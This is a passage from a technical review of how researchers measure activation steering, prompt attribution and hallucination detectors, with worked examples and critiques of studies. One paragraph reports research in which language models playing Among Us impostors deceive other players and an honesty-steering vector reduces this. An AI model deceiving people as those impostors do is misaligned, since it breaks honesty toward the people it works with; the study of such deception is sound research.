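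Herbster and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, but only on the first 50 tokens of each answer. This cutoff makes short and long answers comparable, but it excludes any loop that starts later. The repetition and length measurements detect those later loops.

### Using similarity to check a judge

The main scores in that study come from an LLM judge, which rated honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. On Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest prompt lowered honesty from 93 to 24, and steering raised it to between 62 and 77, depending on the method. Compassion fell from 81 to 25 and recovered to between 71 and 78.

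To check these ratings without a judge, Herbster and colleagues measured how similar the steered answers were to answers the model gave under a good system prompt. For compassion, they took the cosine similarity between whole answers. For honesty, they matched sentences the way BERTScore matches tokens. They argue that one sentence can be deceptive while its neighbours are true, whereas compassion builds up over a whole answer. That is reasonable, but they could have applied both measures to both traits. If both measures favoured the same layers for each trait, readers would know that the agreement with the judge didn't depend on the choice of measure.

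For honesty, similarity was highest with steering at layers 23 to 26, and the judge's score was highest at layer 26. For compassion, both were highest at layer 29. Steered answers at these layers were also much closer to the good answers than the unsteered dishonest or dismissive answers were. These results support the choice of layer, but they are weaker evidence that the judge measures honesty, because steering at a poor layer can leave the bad behaviour in place or damage the text, and either would lower both scores.

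Sentence similarity is a poor test of whether an answer is honest, because an admission and a denial may differ by a single "not". Similarity scores also need a ceiling for comparison, which is the similarity between two good answers to the same prompt.

Herbster and colleagues also had the judge choose the better of two answers, and the resulting ranking of steering strengths matched the ratings. Since the same model judged both tests, any bias it has toward a certain style could affect both. In a stronger check, Xu had 15 people rate answers for their use of analogy without knowing which were steered. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's. They rated unsteered answers at 1.32 out of 5 and steered ones at 3.16, a gap of 1.84. The judge's gap for the same three models, measured on a larger set of questions, was between 0.24 and 0.80. The judge may therefore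 have understated the effect, and researchers can use human labels to estimate and correct this kind of error.

### Measuring side effects separately

A similarity score combines the intended change with any damage. Yang and colleagues keep them apart in a suite of 15 metrics, with which they tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. One metric measures how clearly the output expresses the target concept. Others cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. For metric *k* at steering strength α, the side effect is the loss relative to the unsteered model,

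$$\Delta M^{(k)}(\alpha)=M^{(k)}_{\text{unsteered}}-M^{(k)}_{\text{steered}}(\alpha)$$

with every metric oriented so that higher is better. The table gives results for five methods on the smaller model. Each metric runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
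| A-PSR (learned steering at all layers) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| S-PSR (learned steering at one layer) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| DiffMean (difference between average activations) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The fixed prompt and S-PSR add almost the same amount of the target concept, but S-PSR does far more damage, so a score based on distance from the original output would probably rank it as the stronger intervention. With DiffMean, the losses are nearly as large as the gain.

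Yang and colleagues found no activation steering method that, at any strength, expressed the target concept more strongly than the model-written prompt without causing more side effects. Their summary of side effects weights eleven metrics equally, but the ranking of methods varies between metrics, so a researcher who cares mainly about one should look at that metric alone. GPT-4o-mini rated concept expression, relevance and fluency, so these scores may share its biases.

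Scoring the target concept and fluency separately also reveals changes that a measure of the target alone would miss. For a method called HyperSteer, switching from English prompts to prompts in four other languages left the gain in the target concept at about 0.80 but raised the loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45.

Side effects matter even when the outcome of an experiment is easy to count. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector in the game Among Us, in which two impostors have to deceive the other players. When they steered only the impostors, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one selective method and to 80% with the other. They attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, both methods preserve the model's abilities. But in their own tests, the first method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, from 82.2% to 65.8%, so some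 of those impostors may have lost because they played badly. The second method lowered the score only to 78.9%, so its smaller effect on the win rate is better evidence that steering made the impostors more honest.

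## Attributing generated text to parts of the prompt

Researchers can also intervene on the prompt instead of the activations. In perturbation attribution, they remove one part of the prompt, such as a sentence, rerun the model, and credit that part with the change in the output. A scalarizer turns each output into a number. If the scalarizer is a similarity score, its faults affect the credit each part gets.

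### How the methods assign credit

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time. If *x* is the full prompt, $x_{-s}$ the prompt without part *s*, and *S* the scalarizer's value for a prompt, the attribution is

$$\xi_s=S(x)-S(x_{-s})$$

When *S* is a similarity score, it compares the output for a given prompt with the original output. The original output's similarity to itself is 1, so the attribution is 1 minus the new output's similarity to the original.

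Leave-one-out fails when two parts contain the same information. If a prompt mentions a patient's allergy twice, removing either mention changes nothing, and both score zero. SHAP-like methods therefore remove parts in combination. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For a set *U* of *d* parts,

$$\phi_s=\sum_{A\subseteq U\setminus\{s\}}\frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{s\})-v(A)\big]$$

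where *v(A)* is the score when the prompt contains only the parts in *A*. If either mention of the allergy is enough on its own, each gets half the credit. The drawback is cost, because a prompt with ten parts has 1,024 combinations.

LIME-like methods remove a sample of combinations and fit a linear model to the scores,

$$S\approx w_0+\sum_s w_s z_s$$

where $z_s$ is 1 if the prompt contains part *s* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_s$ is the attribution.

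*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* introduced MExGen, which includes versions of SHAP and LIME that need less compute. Its L-SHAP removes only combinations of neighbouring parts of the prompt, so it would still miss two mentions of an allergy that are far apart. Its C-LIME removes at most two or three parts at once and needs about five to ten outputs per part. MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words.

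Deleting words from a prompt can leave broken text, and the output may change for that reason alone. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the words with fluent alternatives instead, and beat standard LIME by 34% to 135% in AUROC on sentiment, toxicity and syntax tasks. A similar approach using BERT gave no measurable benefit in the MExGen experiments. Whichever result generalises, a better scalarizer does not solve the problem of broken text.

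### How a similarity score credits the wrong part

Suppose a prompt for a medical assistant includes a sentence about a patient's aspirin allergy and an instruction about tone. The model writes "The patient should not take aspirin". A researcher removes each part in turn and scores the new output with ROUGE-L.

| Part removed | New output | ROUGE-L against the original | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
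| Allergy sentence | The patient should take aspirin | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Tone instruction | Aspirin is unsafe here | 0.20 | 0.80 |

By this measure, the tone instruction is almost nine times as important as the allergy. That reasonably explains why the model used these words, but it would badly mislead a doctor who wants to know why the model advised against aspirin.

Another scalarizer keeps the original output fixed and measures how probable it remains when the prompt changes. For an original output *y* of ℓ tokens, the average log probability is

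$$S(x)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

In the example, suppose that each word is one token and has a probability of 0.9 under the full prompt. Without the allergy sentence, the probability of "not" falls to 0.02, so the attribution is ln(0.9/0.02)/6 = 0.63. Without the tone instruction, the model is more likely to start with "Aspirin", and the probability of "The" falls to 0.2, which gives an attribution of 0.25. The allergy sentence now ranks first. In regenerated text, a new opening can change the whole sentence, but here it affects only one token because the model predicts each later word from the original words before it.

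But log probability still depends on wording. If the probability of "The" fell to 0.01, the tone instruction would score 0.75 and rank first again. Asking a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact, "Does the answer advise against aspirin?", gives the allergy an attribution of 1 and the tone instruction 0.

Regenerating the output also introduces sampling variation, so even an irrelevant part of the prompt gets some credit. Shapley values should add up to the difference between the score with all parts and the score with none, but Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that this can fail if the model generates a new answer each time the same combination of parts is evaluated. Storing and reusing each answer restores the property, though it can make the model look less random than it is. Using the log probability of a fixed text avoids this variation because it involves no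 sampling.

### Methods built on similarity

Several attribution methods nevertheless rely on similarity between generated texts. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates Shapley values from the cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts that give less weight to common words. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether these received low scores. The real words scored 0.033 higher on average. However, they also scored 0.017 higher when importance was assigned at random, although that difference should be about zero. About half of TokenSHAP's margin could therefore be due to noise or to the way the test normalises scores.

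Even a clear success on this test would show only that the method can tell real words from irrelevant ones, not that it ranks an allergy above a tone instruction. Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest better similarity measures, possibly using a language model, as future work.

Newer methods compare embeddings. Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and measured the embedding similarity between its answers to shortened lists and its answer to the full one. They judged faster methods, including leave-one-out, by how closely their scores matched the full Shapley values. All the methods used the same similarity score, so this comparison can't show whether a symptom that changed the diagnosis got more credit than one that changed only the phrasing.

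*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) uses Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the word embeddings of one text have to move to match those of another. It compares texts in an embedding space to reduce the influence of wording. This should help with paraphrases but, as with BERTScore, a missing "not" would still change the score very little.

Some methods score sources without removing any from the prompt. *TokenShapley* (2025) includes a baseline that scores each source by how similar its embedding is to the answer's. In *MaxShapley* (2025), an LLM judge splits the answer into key points and grades how well each source supports each point. This gave more stable results than having a judge grade a new answer for every combination of sources. But a source can resemble or support an answer that the model would have given without it, so neither score is evidence that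 the source caused the answer.

### How much the choice of scalarizer matters

The MExGen paper compared six scalarizers by computing attributions with each one and measuring the rank correlation between the results, which is 1 if two scalarizers put the parts of the prompt in the same order. The table gives the correlation between log probability and each of five text-based scalarizers. DistilBART generated the summaries of news articles, and Flan-T5-Large generated the answers to questions about short passages.

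| Text-based scalarizer | What it measures | Summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Token-by-token similarity of the new and original outputs | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine between the two whole outputs | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Entailment | Log-odds that the two outputs entail each other | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | How readily a summarization model would produce the original output from the new one | 0.46 | 0.47 |
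| BARTScore | Nearly the same as SUMM | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-based scalarizers agree much better with each other, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 on the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 on the answers, probably partly because they score the same texts. The models used greedy decoding, so each shortened prompt has only one output, and an accident of wording in that output affects all five scores. Agreement between BERTScore and embedding similarity is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

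BARTScore and SUMM also use a model's probabilities. For the summaries, that model was DistilBART itself, yet the two had the lowest correlations with log probability. They measure how probable the original summary is given the new summary, while log probability measures how probable it is given the shortened article.

Rank correlations may exaggerate the practical disagreement, because they weight the order of trivial and important parts equally. For C-LIME's attributions of the answers, the rank correlations with log probability were 0.37 to 0.39, but the cosine similarities between the lists of attributions were 0.82 to 0.86. Cosine depends mostly on the largest values, so the scalarizers probably gave similar scores to the few words that mattered most. For the summaries, the cosines were only 0.58 to 0.72, which suggests that the disagreement extends to important phrases.

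### Circular evaluation

Researchers usually evaluate attributions with a perturbation curve. They remove more and more of the prompt, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and plot how far the output moves from the original. A steep curve is supposed to mean that the method found the parts the model relied on. But measuring the change in the output again requires a scalarizer.

In the aspirin example, ROUGE-L ranks the tone instruction first. Removing that instruction lowers ROUGE-L by 0.80, while removing the allergy first would lower it by only 0.09. The wrong ranking therefore has a much better curve when evaluated with ROUGE-L, but the ranking that puts the allergy first would have the better curve when evaluated with the yes-or-no question.

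The MExGen experiments show the same circularity on real data. When the researchers used several scalarizers for evaluation, each set of attributions generally scored best under the scalarizer that had produced it. Log probability was the most robust choice because its attributions also scored well under other scalarizers, so the researchers recommend it whenever it is available.

Perturbation curves are still useful for comparing algorithms that share a scalarizer. On DistilBART's news summaries, the area under the curve was 13.6 for C-LIME, 13.8 for L-SHAP and 13.1 for leave-one-out, compared with 9.4 for PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP library. All four used log probability, so none had an advantage over the others from matching the evaluation. C-LIME also beat PartitionSHAP when it used BERTScore and the evaluation used log probability, which is better evidence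 for BERTScore than any test that uses BERTScore for both attribution and evaluation.

The circularity matters more when one of the methods has no scalarizer. In the MExGen experiments, language models also ranked the parts of an article that had been most important for their own summaries. For Granite 3.3 on one news dataset, C-LIME's area was twice that of the model's own ranking when log probability was the scalarizer (18.9 against 9.5), but only 24% larger with BARTScore (15.4 against 12.4). C-LIME used the evaluation's scalarizer in both cases, and the model's own ranking used none. The size of the advantage therefore depends as much on the scalarizer as on the quality of the model's self-explanation.

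An outside task can provide a less circular test. *RepoShapley* (2026) attributes code completions to pieces of code retrieved from the same project, then uses the attributions to train a model to select useful pieces. The model performed best when the attributions were based on log probability rather than on exact match or edit similarity, which measures surface likeness. Exact match gave no credit to code that made the right completion more likely if the output still didn't match exactly.

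In MExGen's user study, 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company compared highlighted versions of news articles and judged which one better explained how DistilBART had produced its summary. BERTScore's highlights beat those from log probability by 57% to 35% on this question, and participants preferred them by 64% to 31%. The 95% interval for the 57% runs from 50% to 65%, so the majority may be slim. The 2024 version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* notes that the automated evaluation did not show this advantage.

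They also caution that the study measures how people perceive an explanation, not necessarily how faithful it is. The participants saw the article, the summary and the highlights, but not what the model wrote when parts of the article were missing. They could judge whether the highlighted passages looked like good reasons for the summary, but a model may depend on passages that look irrelevant to a person. The study therefore doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that text-only access may sometimes be no worse than access to probabilities.

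### Attribution within reasoning text

The same approach can attribute one step of a model's reasoning to earlier steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, which uses log probability as its scalarizer. It splits the prompt and the reasoning into units, usually removes one unit at a time, and has the model recompute the probabilities of all the later units without generating new text. A linear fit then scores how important each earlier unit is to each later one. A text of 100 units takes about 100 passes through the model, far fewer than resampling each step many times would.

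AttriCoT tests a different claim from resampling, because it keeps the later steps fixed. Suppose a model writes "12 × 4 = 48", then "48 + 2 = 50", then "The answer is 50". Removing only the first step hardly affects the probability of the answer, because the second step already contains 50. AttriCoT would attribute the second step to the first, but would give the first step a low direct score for the answer. That low score doesn't mean the model would have reached the same answer without the first step.

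Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT with perturbation curves for four reasoning models on five datasets. The closest competitor was a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the ones the model wrote. On school maths problems, AttriCoT's area under the curve was 3% to 19% larger than that of the better version of this method. On logic puzzles, the two methods' areas were within 4% of each other, and the masking method's was slightly larger for one model.

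The evaluation is circular in the same way as MExGen's, because it measures the fall in the log probability of the original text, which AttriCoT also uses as its scalarizer. Some of AttriCoT's lead may come from this match. The masking method did not have this advantage, which makes its results on the puzzles more impressive. Asking language models to rank the steps produced much smaller areas, but these rankings also lacked the advantage. A more independent test would remove the highest-ranked steps, let the model continue, and count how often its final answer changes.

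### Choosing a scalarizer

If the claim is about what led the model to write a particular text, the log probability of that text is the best default. The researcher needs a model that can return the probability of any given token, because removing an important part of the prompt can push the original words off a list of the few most likely tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the probability of the response, but without deleting anything. It compares that probability under the original prompt with the probability when one prompt token could be any token in the vocabulary.

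When a model returns only text, *RoPE-LIME* (2026) obtains probabilities from an open model. This avoids generating a new output for every shortened prompt, but the open model may rely on different parts of the prompt from the model under study. The alternative is to regenerate the text and use several different kinds of scalarizer. On the news summaries, the rank correlation was 0.91 between BERTScore and embedding similarity and 0.95 between BARTScore and SUMM, so using both scalarizers from either pair adds little. Combining BERTScore with an entailment model would be more informative. If a part of the prompt ranks high with one and low with the other, the researcher should read the outputs before drawing a conclusion about that part.

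When the claim concerns one fact or decision, the scalarizer should measure only that. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) studies whether a number mentioned in a prompt biases a model's numerical estimates. It divides the prompt into four fields and scores each by its effect on the log probability of specific candidate answers, so the wording of a longer response doesn't matter. For free-form answers, the researcher can generate ten outputs per prompt, have an LLM judge answer a yes-or-no question about each, and use the share of "yes" verdicts as the score. Suppose all ten outputs advise against aspirin with the full prompt. If only one does without the allergy sentence, that sentence gets an attribution of 0.9. If nine do without the tone instruction, the instruction gets 0.1, a difference that sampling alone could easily produce.

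## Labelling answers right or wrong by overlap

Researchers also use similarity scores to label a model's answers as right or wrong, then use the labels to test something else. This is common in work on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The claim is usually that a model's activations or output probabilities reveal when its answer is wrong. A typical test has four steps:

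1. The model answers questions that have known (gold) answers.
2. A detector gives each answer a number, computed from activations or probabilities, that should be higher for wrong answers.
3. The researchers compute ROUGE-L between each answer and the gold answer. They label the answer right if the F1 score reaches a cutoff such as 0.3, and wrong otherwise.
4. They compute the AUROC, here the probability that the detector scores a random answer labelled wrong above a random answer labelled right.

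The AUROC therefore measures how well the detector predicts ROUGE-L, which is useful only if ROUGE-L labels the answers correctly. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists how 14 papers tested their measures of a model's uncertainty. Nine of the papers used an overlap metric for at least some of their labels.

### Labelling errors unrelated to the detector

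Let *A* be the AUROC the detector would have with perfect labels. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right. The AUROC compares one answer from each group, and either may be mislabelled, so there are four kinds of pair. Suppose the errors are independent of the detector, so that mislabelled answers get the same detector scores as other answers that are really right or really wrong, respectively.

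| Answer labelled right is really | Answer labelled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector scores the answer labelled wrong higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| right | right | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=0.5+(A-0.5)(1-a-b)$$

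With 15% errors in each group, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent formula in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* and point out that errors of this kind don't favour any detector, so the ranking stays the same on average (provided *a* + *b* is below 1). But the differences between detectors also shrink. A gap of 0.03 becomes 0.021, and a researcher would need about twice as many answers to detect it.

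The loss is larger when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the labelling flips 10% of all labels at random. The group labelled wrong then contains 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so *b* is 0.5, and the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

### Errors that follow answer length

ROUGE-L's errors are not random. If an answer of *n* words contains all *m* words of the gold answer in order, its recall is 1 and its precision is *m/n*, so

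$$F_1=\frac{2m}{m+n}$$

If the gold answer is one word, an answer can have at most five words to count as right with an F1 cutoff of 0.3, and at most three with a cutoff of 0.5. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies with a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813". The gold answer is "1813", so the reply has an F1 score of 0.15 and counts as wrong. In another of their examples, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes" and counts as right.

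These errors inflate the AUROC of a detector that tracks length. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length then carries no information about correctness, so a detector that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose ROUGE-L labels the 25 long right answers as wrong. All 25 answers still labelled right are short, while 50 of the 75 labelled wrong are long. With ties counted as half, the detector's measured AUROC is 50/75 + 0.5 × 25/75 = 0.83. The formula for independent errors would have predicted 0.5.

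Many real detectors do depend on length. One common measure of uncertainty is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer looks far less certain. Another detector, eRank, measures how many directions a model's activations spread over. It is computed from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, with $p_k$ the share of eigenvalue *k* in their sum:

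$$\text{eRank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

If the matrix covers only the answer's tokens, it has at most *T* non-zero eigenvalues for an answer of *T* tokens, so its eRank cannot exceed *T*. A short answer therefore has a low eRank whether or not it is right.

Labelling errors that depend on the answer can also lower a detector's AUROC, if the detector tends to rank the mislabelled answers contrary to their assigned labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark with three sets of labels that contain deliberate, sample-dependent noise, and reports that label noise hinders detection.

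### Six detectors with two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by evaluating the same detectors twice, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from an LLM judge. They used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA, and 4,150 from SQuAD, a reading test whose passages they left out. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered the questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with the gold answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal.

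The six detectors use different kinds of evidence. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own answer a low probability. Length-normalised entropy averages a similar quantity over ten sampled answers, and semantic entropy first groups those answers by meaning. Eigenscore measures how much the activations vary between the sampled answers. LogDet and eRank measure how widely the activations spread within one answer. Janiak and colleagues added baselines that use only the answer's length. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

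| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.604 | 0.509 |
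| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.890 | 0.643 | 0.771 | 0.743 |

*The prompts contained no example answers.*

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, answer length outperforms every real detector under ROUGE-L labels. Among the real detectors, eRank ranks first under ROUGE-L labels and semantic entropy ranks first under judge labels, so the choice of labels would change which method a researcher picks.

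Random errors cannot explain these results. ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of the answers right, while the judge labelled 39.0% right, so at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled wrong were right by the judge's labels. If those errors had been independent of perplexity, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.584 with the judge's labels to 0.556 or less with ROUGE-L's, but it rose to 0.852.

For Llama, however, ROUGE-L understated three of the six detectors. Their average AUROC rose when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's: perplexity from 0.715 to 0.725, semantic entropy from 0.751 to 0.760, and length-normalised entropy from 0.547 to 0.617. The last two had only moderate correlations with length, 0.44 and 0.31, so they gained less from the length errors while other errors pulled their scores towards 0.5. Perplexity does not fit this explanation, because its correlation with length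 was 0.84 and yet its average hardly changed.

The two sets of labels agreed better when the prompt contained five examples with short answers such as "Paris". Llama adopted the format, and ROUGE-L labelled 28.1% of its NQ-Open answers right while the judge labelled 29.2% right, compared with 24.2% and 43.2% without examples. The average AUROC of its perplexity was almost the same under both sets of labels. Mistral kept writing longer answers, and the AUROC of its perplexity on NQ-Open still fell from 0.804 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.632 with the judge's. A researcher can therefore reduce the problem by getting the model to answer in the same format as the gold answers, but should check that it does.

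Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic metric would not have helped. Janiak and colleagues measured how well five metrics separated answers the judge labelled right from the rest. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE had the highest AUROC for both models (0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral), compared with 0.769 and 0.730 for BERTScore.

### Problems in the evidence

The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9%, the figure for perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That figure is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual for a drop, gives 31.5%. The paper uses both methods in different tables, so eRank's average drop for Llama is 20.2% in one and 16.7% in another. Neither method suits AUROC well, because random guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%.

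The evidence for the judge's labels comes from a human study in which three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, with good agreement. Precision here is the share of answers labelled wrong that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method labelled wrong.

| Labelling method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
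| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

These figures fit a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. ROUGE-L and the judge each identified 67 of the 70 wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also labelled 100 right answers as wrong, compared with 24 for the judge. Its main fault here is rejecting right answers, whereas the paper's discussion describes the opposite fault, that such metrics "consistently reward fluent yet factually incorrect responses".

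The text of *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also contradicts its table on precision. The August preprint calls ROUGE's precision high in two places, and the version published in November corrects only one of them. The table is more trustworthy, because the counts above reproduce all of its figures, including the agreement with people.

A precision of 0.401 is a poor estimate for ordinary answers because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Across all answers given without examples in the prompt, ROUGE's precision against the judge's labels averaged 0.629 for Mistral and 0.728 for Llama. The judge may also do better on ordinary answers than on Janiak and colleagues' sample.

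Another problem is that Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination, although a model that declines to answer has not stated anything false. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the NQ-Open questions, about 27% of the answers the judge labelled wrong. A detector could get part of its AUROC by recognising stock refusals.

The direction of some detectors is also unclear. Mistral's perplexity correlates with length at −0.42, so longer answers tend to have lower perplexity. ROUGE-L labels almost all long answers wrong, so high perplexity should indicate an answer labelled *right*, with an AUROC below 0.5. The published value is 0.852. Janiak and colleagues may have reversed a detector's direction whenever it scored below 0.5, which would also explain why none of their published AUROCs is below 0.5. If so, the two columns for perplexity might refer to opposite directions.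 In real use, a researcher has to fix the direction before seeing the labels.

The same doubt applies to eRank. Janiak and colleagues expected low values to indicate hallucination, but Mistral's eRank correlates with length at 0.80. Its AUROC of 0.925 under ROUGE-L labels therefore probably comes from high values indicating hallucination, contrary to the theory behind the detector.

None of this overturns the main finding. The shares of answers labelled right differ so much between ROUGE-L and the judge that the labels must matter, and length alone scores 0.934 with one set of labels and 0.634 with the other. But the paper's individual AUROCs are not reliable to the three decimal places it reports.

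### Repeating the answer

Janiak and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no facts, but it lowers ROUGE-L's precision. A correct five-word answer to a question with a one-word gold answer has an F1 score of 0.33. Repeating the answer once lowers the score to 0.18 and changes the label from right to wrong.

| Dataset | AUROC, original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
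|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

So a researcher could raise a detector's apparent performance from 0.852 to 0.964 without improving the detector. The experiment doesn't show how much length inflates results for normal answers, which rarely repeat themselves. The paper also doesn't say whether the detector's scores were recomputed on the repeated text, so the rise may come from changes in the labels alone or in both the labels and the scores.

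It doesn't name the detector either. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity in the main results. On SQuAD, however, this test starts at an AUROC of 0.842, while the main results give perplexity 0.516. Both figures remain in the published version. The higher one looks more plausible given the values for the other two datasets, but the average in the main results uses the lower one.

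### Length as a real signal

Length can predict errors even when the labels are good. With examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, above Eigenscore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635) but below semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the average length scored 0.721 and the standard deviation of the ten lengths scored 0.751, both below perplexity (0.784).

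According to the paper's introduction, simple length measures can match or exceed detectors such as semantic entropy. In this comparison, they did so for only two of the six combinations of model and dataset. Average length was ahead on Mistral's SQuAD answers, by 0.705 to 0.698, and tied on Llama's NQ-Open answers.

A detector that tracks length may therefore be useful in practice, but it is poor evidence for a claim about activations, because anyone can count the words in an answer without looking inside the model. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89 for Mistral. A detector supports the claim that activations contain information about correctness only if it predicts errors better than length does on the same labels.

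How well length separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the prompt. In a further experiment, Janiak and colleagues asked Mistral for answers of different lengths. Wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones when the prompt asked for brevity, but the averages were almost exactly the same when it asked for detail, so length would have been nearly useless there.

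Accuracy also fell from about 70% to 60% when the model wrote in detail. The paper interprets this inconsistently, calling length a contributing cause of hallucination in the main text but denying in an appendix that it is a direct cause. A longer answer usually contains more claims, and a judge can reject it for any one of them, so accuracy could fall even if the model were just as likely to get the central fact right.

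### Uncertainty measures and the choice of labels

Santilli and colleagues found the same interaction between length and labels in a broader set of tests. They evaluated eight uncertainty measures on four datasets and four models, with seven ways of labelling the answers. Counts of tokens or characters were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from LLM judges.

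That last result differs from *The Illusion of Progress*, where length stayed competitive when a judge labelled the answers. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a brief but complete sentence, which would make right and wrong answers more similar in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer, and their models tended to answer briefly when they were right and at length when they were wrong.

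The human check by Santilli and colleagues is more representative because they drew 450 question–answer pairs at random from three datasets. Four people rated each answer. A prompted LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the raters. ROUGE-L recall came next, with a cutoff of 1.0, so an answer counted as correct only if it contained every word of the gold answer in order.

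Recall does not fall when an answer gets longer. With a cutoff of 1.0, it accepts the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* and rejects "23 episodes". It still rejects synonyms, and it accepts an answer that lists several candidates, such as "Paris, Lyon or Marseille", if one of them is right. It may be a reasonable choice for short factual answers when researchers can't use a judge, provided they check for lists.

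The cutoff is another source of error. Most of the papers that Santilli and colleagues list used 0.5 for ROUGE-L F1. Janiak and colleagues call 0.3 the standard and attribute it to earlier work, but Santilli and colleagues say that work applied 0.3 to a different word-overlap score. The best cutoff varied by dataset and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were, so a value from another paper may be badly wrong for a new model.

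A probe trained on ROUGE-L F1 labels can learn to recognise long answers. It would still score well on held-out questions labelled the same way, because those labels contain the same errors. A small test set with human labels would reveal the problem.

Researchers can also distort a comparison unintentionally through their choice of labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the labelling method that made each detector look best, and counted how often the detector then ranked in the top three. They used the average over several LLM judges as the standard for comparison.

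| Detector | Share of tests in the top three, average of judges | With the most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

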